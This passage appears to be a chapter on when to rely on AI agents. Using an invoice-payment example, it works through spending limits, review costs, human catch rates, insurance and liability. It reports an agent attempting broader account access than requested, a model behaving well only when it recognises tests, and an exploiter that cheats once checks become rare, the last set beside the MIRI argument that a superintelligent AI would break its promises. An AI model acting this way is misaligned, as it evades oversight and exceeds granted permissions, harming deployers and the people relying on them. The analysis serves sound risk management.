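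An agent's failures usually affect the deployer, meaning whoever puts the agent to work, more directly than the vendor. The invoice company, for example, needs its suppliers to keep delivering. But a stranger whose data the agent leaks may never deal with the company or its vendor again, so protecting that person depends more on the law.

### Whether an AI's promise is worth anything

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humanity shouldn't make deals with an AI that could become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives two reasons. First, people evolved a dislike of cheating because that dislike was useful among neighbours who dealt with each other repeatedly, and training is unlikely to give an AI the same instinct. Second, a superintelligent AI would have no practical reason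 to keep its word, because nobody could punish it afterwards for cheating.

Even if the AI could commit itself sincerely, we would still have to distinguish that commitment from a false one. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer gains $2,000 or loses $8,000, so by Coleman's condition the car needs more than an 80% chance of working. But a dishonest seller who sees that the buyer can't tell good cars from bad ones will offer a bad one, so the buyer can't estimate p, the chance that the car works, from the share of good cars on the lot.

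The same researchers found that promises can work between programs that can read each other's code. Their program FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and two FairBots do cooperate. People can't yet inspect an AI in this way. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test resembles a seller who is honest only with mechanics.

One reply is that training shapes how models behave, whether or not it gives them anything like human honour. The drop from 39% to 3.1% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 fits this, although part of the drop may be due to the model recognising tests. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but expects that a superintelligence would not. Nobody can check that prediction on today's agents. The evolutionary argument also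 seems inconclusive, because developers can deliberately train for promise-keeping, while evolution had no such goal.

Another reply is that the company doesn't need the agent to keep promises if the developer or vendor has to pay when it misbehaves. This works as long as they can pay and a court can make them. It doesn't answer the argument about superintelligence, since an AI that nobody could stop would be beyond its developer's control too.

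The invoice company can cancel its agent, so it isn't in the position the argument describes. The argument's claim that a weaker AI can't make promises on behalf of a stronger one still applies, though. The vendor's own promises carry over when it replaces the model, because the vendor still has to answer for them.

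## Changing the terms with limits, checks and insurance

The invoice company may never be able to prove that runaway batches are rare enough, but it can reduce what one costs. At the pessimistic rate of 1 in 10,000 invoices, batches of $40,000 leave the company losing $2.14 per invoice. Suppose its payment software now refuses any payment or batch above $5,000, and the clerk pays the 5% of invoices that exceed this limit:

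- Runaway batches add $0.50 to the expected harm instead of $4.00, so the total falls from $6.10 to $2.60 for each invoice the agent handles.
- The expected benefit is still $3.96, which leaves a net gain of $1.36.
- The agent handles 95% of the invoices, so the average over all of them is $1.29.

The agent is as likely to fail as before. The company gives up about 7 cents per invoice by sending the large ones to the clerk, but it now comes out ahead whether the rate of runaway batches is at the low or high end of its estimate.

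### Limits, permissions and delays

A limit works only if something other than the agent enforces it. The model may ignore an instruction to pay no more than $5,000, so the payment software has to enforce the cap. The software also has to stop an oversized batch from going out as eight batches of $5,000, which it could do by holding each batch until it has matched the previous one to purchase orders.

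The company could also restrict the agent to paying accounts already on file. Suppose this limit prevents 90% of payments to wrong accounts but sends the clerk another 4% of invoices, from suppliers that are new or have changed banks. The table gives the average net gain over all invoices.

| Terms | Invoices left to the clerk | Net gain at 1 runaway batch in 50,000 | Net gain at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
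| No restrictions | 0% | $1.06 | −$2.14 |
| $5,000 limit | 5% | $1.67 | $1.29 |
| Only accounts on file | 4% | $2.31 | −$0.76 |
| Both | 9% | $2.83 | $2.47 |

Restricting the accounts is worth more than the limit if runaway batches are as rare as the company hopes, but if they are more common, the company still loses money without a limit, even with the accounts restricted. With both measures, the company gains more at the pessimistic rate than it originally expected to gain at the optimistic rate.

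Tighter limits can cost more than they save. Suppose a $2,000 limit left 60% of invoices to the clerk and cut the average loss from a wrong account to $1,500. At the pessimistic rate, the net gain would fall from $1.29 under the $5,000 limit to 96 cents, because the company would lose most of the savings it adopted the agent for.

Someone other than the agent should also choose its permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account, and an automated check stopped it.

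A delay can make some harm reversible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends stricter limits on authority for irreversible actions, such as a financial trade, than for drafting an email. In the earlier example, the company noticed 60% of misdirected payments in time and the bank recalled half of those. If holding payments for a day raised the recall rate to 90%, permanent losses would fall from 1 in 2,000 invoices to about 1 in 3,000, which would save 51 cents per invoice. The delay doesn't help with the 40% that nobody notices, but it is worth it if the company loses less than 51 cents per invoice in early-payment discounts.

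**Staged authority.** The company can start with a low limit and raise it as the agent's record grows. Before counting runaway batches, the company gains about $1.86 per invoice from using the agent. If a runaway batch can cost M dollars, a rate of 1.86/M such batches per invoice would cancel that gain. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes 3M/1.86 clean invoices, or about 1.6 for every dollar of the limit. A $5,000 limit therefore requires about 8,000 clean invoices, which would take the company ten months, while a possible loss of $40,000 requires about 64,500. This schedule protects better against accidents than against a fraudster who waits for the limit to rise.

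### When a check pays

Let c be the cost of a check per invoice, H the expected harm from the failures it could catch, and d the share of that harm it prevents. Without the check, the company bears H. With it, the company bears c plus the harm that gets through, (1 − d)H. The check pays when

c + (1 − d)H < H

which simplifies to c < dH, or d > c/H. The cost must be less than the detection rate times the expected harm.

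Suppose a second person could review each payment for $1.50. At the original rates, the expected harm H from wrong accounts and runaway batches is $2.30 per payment, so the review is worth its cost only if it catches more than 65% of them. If runaway batches occur at the pessimistic rate, H rises to $5.50 and the reviewer needs to catch only 27%. With the $5,000 limit in place at the original rates, H falls to $1.60 and the reviewer would have to catch 94%, so a company that has already capped the damage has less reason to pay for review.

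Each false alarm, in which the reviewer sends a correct payment to the clerk, costs the company $5 in a lost saving and a wasted fee. If this happens to 2% of payments, the check costs another 10 cents per invoice and has to catch about 70% of incorrect payments instead of 65%.

Checking only the riskiest invoices is much more cost-effective than checking all of them. If 80% of wrong-account payments occur on the 10% of invoices with new or changed bank details, reviewing only those costs 15 cents per invoice, averaged across all invoices, and could prevent up to $1.20 of expected harm. The review is worthwhile if it catches more than 12.5% of the wrong-account payments in that group.

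If the company instead checks a random share s of payments, it gains s(dH − c), which is largest when s is either zero or 100%. So for catching accidents, one of those two extremes is always at least as good as checking a random 10%. The reasons to check a random sample are to see whether the failure rate has changed and to deter a vendor that might cheat.

### How well people catch errors

Anthropic tested human review in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or refused commands proposed by its programming agent, Claude Code. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a proposed command with a clearly dangerous one. Testers refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. They refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more approval requests.

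A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the invoice agent's severe failures would save the company 31 cents per invoice but cost $1.50, turning the net gain of $1.06 into a loss of 13 cents. Even the targeted review of new bank details would barely cover its cost, and it would lose money once the reviewer got tired.

Clerks may do better than this, because they know the suppliers and comparing two account numbers is easier than judging a command. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, because they were working in a test environment.

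Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because people use its agent more when it interrupts them less. The catch rate alone also doesn't show that the check works well, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and people caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. If the two had failed independently, people would have caught about 16. Adding a tired person behind an automated check may therefore help less than their separate catch rates suggest.

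Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts, so they seem more willing to object to a whole plan than to a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

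People also require manual approval less often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to step in when something goes wrong instead of approving actions in advance.

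That is a sensible way to supervise programming, where the user can usually restore the old version of a file. It wouldn't suit payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts. In the same study, only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, but nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The share would be far higher for an agent whose job is to send money.

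### Relying too much and relying on the wrong answers

When people accept bad advice from an AI system, the obvious remedy is to tell them to trust it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show why this may not help. They look at cases where a person's own first judgement differs from the AI's, and define her reliance level as the share of those cases in which she goes with the AI. They then divide the loss from her mistakes into two parts:

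- Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It is the gap between the best possible result and the best result anyone could get at her reliance level.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. It is the gap between the best result at her reliance level and the result she actually gets.

Suppose a clerk's first judgement differs from the agent's on 100 payments, and the agent is wrong about 20 of them. Making a wrong payment costs $3,000 and refusing a correct one costs $5. If the clerk approves all 100, she loses $60,000. Anyone who approved them all would lose the same amount, so this is all reliance loss. A second clerk refuses 20, which is the right number, but only 3 of those are wrong. She loses $51,085, all of it discrimination loss. Showing her the account on file next to the account on the invoice might fix the problem, whereas telling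 her to be more suspicious would be a poor remedy.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people over-relied on it, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept.

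They reanalysed a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by adding human judgement. If an invoice agent became that much better than the clerk at part of the job, her review of that part would mostly add cost.

In a third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. They did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no. Similarly, the invoice company could ask its reviewer how likely a payment is to be correct, then itself apply the 92% threshold for small errors.

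### Trust as checking less

In everyday speech, trusting someone often means no longer checking what they do. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a measure that doesn't depend on what either party thinks or feels. In its model, two players meet repeatedly and can cooperate or cheat each time. Checking what the other player did lowers a player's own payoff.

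The model's trusting strategy starts by checking every round and copying the partner's last move. Once the partner has cooperated often enough, it keeps cooperating and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals cheating, it permanently returns to checking every round. The model also includes a strategy designed to exploit the trusting one by cooperating until the checks become rare and then always cheating.

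The table applies their payoff formulas to 50 rounds, with the first three fully checked. Mutual cooperation earns 1 point a round, cheating a cooperator earns 2 points, which is the greatest temptation in the model, and each check subtracts 0.25 points.

| Chance of a check in each later round | Total for the exploiter | Total for an honest partner who uses the trusting strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 46 |
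| 4% | 45 | 49 |
| 2% | 64 | 49 |

When 25% of rounds are checked on average, cheating is a bad choice. Reducing the checks to 2% raises the honest partner's total by only about 3 points but makes cheating the better choice. Checking every round would use up 12.5 points, compared with fewer than 4 for the trusting strategy when it checks 25% of rounds.

Perret and colleagues then simulated populations of players who copied whichever strategies earned more. The trusting strategy did well in several kinds of game, even with exploiters around. It increased cooperation most where the temptation to cheat was high. When players sometimes cheated by mistake, it increased cooperation in every kind of game they studied, because a player who isn't checking doesn't notice an occasional slip and so doesn't retaliate.

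The paper compares the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. The comparison is useful, but the exploiter can't tell which rounds its partner will check. An agent that could tell would cheat only in unchecked rounds, and the table would overstate how well occasional checks work. The simulations also fix the amount of checking in advance, so they don't show how much is best.

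An agent that needs constant checking would save the invoice company little. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-stakes tasks, monitoring can make an AI system more expensive than a person. In the company's model, that happens when supervision rises from $2 to about $3.10 per invoice. They also stress the need to know how many agents one person can oversee without tiring and missing errors. The company should therefore reduce its checks where the possible damage is small or reversible, and keep its limits in place however good the agent's record becomes.

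### What insurance costs and what it reveals

An insurer has to charge the expected loss plus a margin for costs, uncertainty and profit. At a rate of one per 50,000 invoices, the company expects to lose $8,000 a year to runaway batches. With a 30% margin, full cover would cost $10,400 a year, and the net gain per invoice would fall from $1.06 to $0.82.

Insurance therefore makes the company slightly worse off on average, but it can still be a good purchase. For the owner whose $200,000 business couldn't survive a $40,000 loss, using the agent meant an expected net loss of $2.14 per invoice. With cover that pays in full and on time, she can expect to gain 82 cents per invoice, the same as everyone else.

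An insurer's quote is also evidence about the risk, because the insurer has money at stake. If it asked for $52,000 and its margin was 30%, its estimate of the chance of a runaway batch would be five times the company's. The inference is rough, because the company doesn't know the margin and an insurer may charge extra simply because it is unsure of the risk.

The price of insurance also depends on who else buys it. A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, found that more than 90% of businesses think they need cover for AI risks and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Firms that used generative AI heavily or had already experienced a serious incident were more interested. If mostly high-risk firms buy, insurers have to raise their prices, and a careful company's quote will be higher than its own risk justifies.

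Some insurers are refusing to cover the risk at all. In 2026, an industry body that writes standard policy forms introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). They concern injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so they wouldn't affect cover for the invoice company's own double payments. In 2025, the insurer Berkley had already introduced a broader, "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes.

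An exclusion is harder to interpret than a price. It could mean that the insurer expects heavy losses, that it can't estimate them, or that it fears one fault will hit thousands of customers at once. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, says that without them underwriters might refuse to cover a customer at all. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, acts for the companies that buy insurance. It has called excluding AI a "backward step" and will advise clients to switch insurers if theirs imposes an exclusion, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The same report cites an estimate by the broker Aon that over 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers falls under policies that don't mention AI, so many companies may not know whether they are covered until they claim.

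**Cover for agents.** Other insurers are selling explicit AI cover. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that from January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell small and mid-size US businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval. The policy may also cover misdirected transactions. This is close to what the invoice company needs, though the company would have to read the limits and conditions.

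Insurance can make a company less careful. If the insurer pays for every runaway batch, the company has less reason to keep its $5,000 limit, which costs it 7 cents per invoice. Insurers can respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer or by setting conditions. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers have begun to distinguish supervised AI from fully autonomous systems, and recommends that they ask who is accountable for each system and what it can reach. Harbor, a start-up described in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), wants to monitor its customers' agents, block bad actions and bear the remaining risk. Such arrangements can reduce the number of failures, while insurance alone only changes who bears the $40,000 loss.

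### Who has to pay

Liability also moves losses between people. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* places responsibility on whoever relies on an agent, because they could have arranged an alternative in case it failed. The invoice company should therefore keep someone available who can pay the bills by hand. But this seems less fair as a rule about blame, since a vendor may be able to prevent a fault that no customer could see.

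Insurance for these claims is uncertain too. If one firm's agent breaks into another firm's systems, the victim's cyber policy may pay, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). The cyber policy of the firm that ran the agent may not cover the claim unless the event meets the policy's definition of a "system failure". As of July 2026, there was no leading court case on how to read the new AI exclusions, according to Insurance Journal.

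The rules differ between fields, and so do the sensible terms for relying on an agent.

**Payments.** Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a consumer who promptly reports a stolen bank card can lose at most $50. The rule doesn't protect business accounts, such as the invoice company's. It also generally treats a transfer as authorised if the consumer gave her card or code to the person who made it. It is unclear how this applies to a consumer who gave an AI agent her login. That uncertainty is a reason to give the agent a separate account with little money in it.

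In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. A company can afford errors of this size, so it can let an AI agent answer customers' questions freely if it limits the refunds the agent can promise.

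In medicine, a wrong decision can do harm that no payment can reverse. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has allowed health insurers to refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed doctor or other qualified professional makes the decision. The law doesn't stop software from approving care, so it requires human judgement only for the decisions most likely to hurt the patient.

### When to recalculate

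A new model may fail in different ways, so the company should repeat its trial and start a new count of clean invoices. It can keep the limit lower until the new count is high enough. New tools and permissions add possible failures that aren't on the old list. For example, access to the supplier database would let the agent change the account numbers that the payment software checks.

The terms can also change without any decision by the company using the agent. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, which replaced requests for approval with an automated check. Some customers may have been counting on those requests. An insurer can add an AI exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal.

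After an incident, the company should update its estimated rate as well as fix the cause. Suppose it began with other firms' records of 1 runaway batch in 15,000 invoices, and then had one in its own first 10,000. Under the formula for combining records, its estimate becomes 2 in 25,000, or 1 in 12,500. Without a limit, it should now expect to lose $1.34 per invoice, so it should stop using the agent until it has fixed the cause. With the $5,000 limit, it can still expect to gain about $1.40 per invoice.
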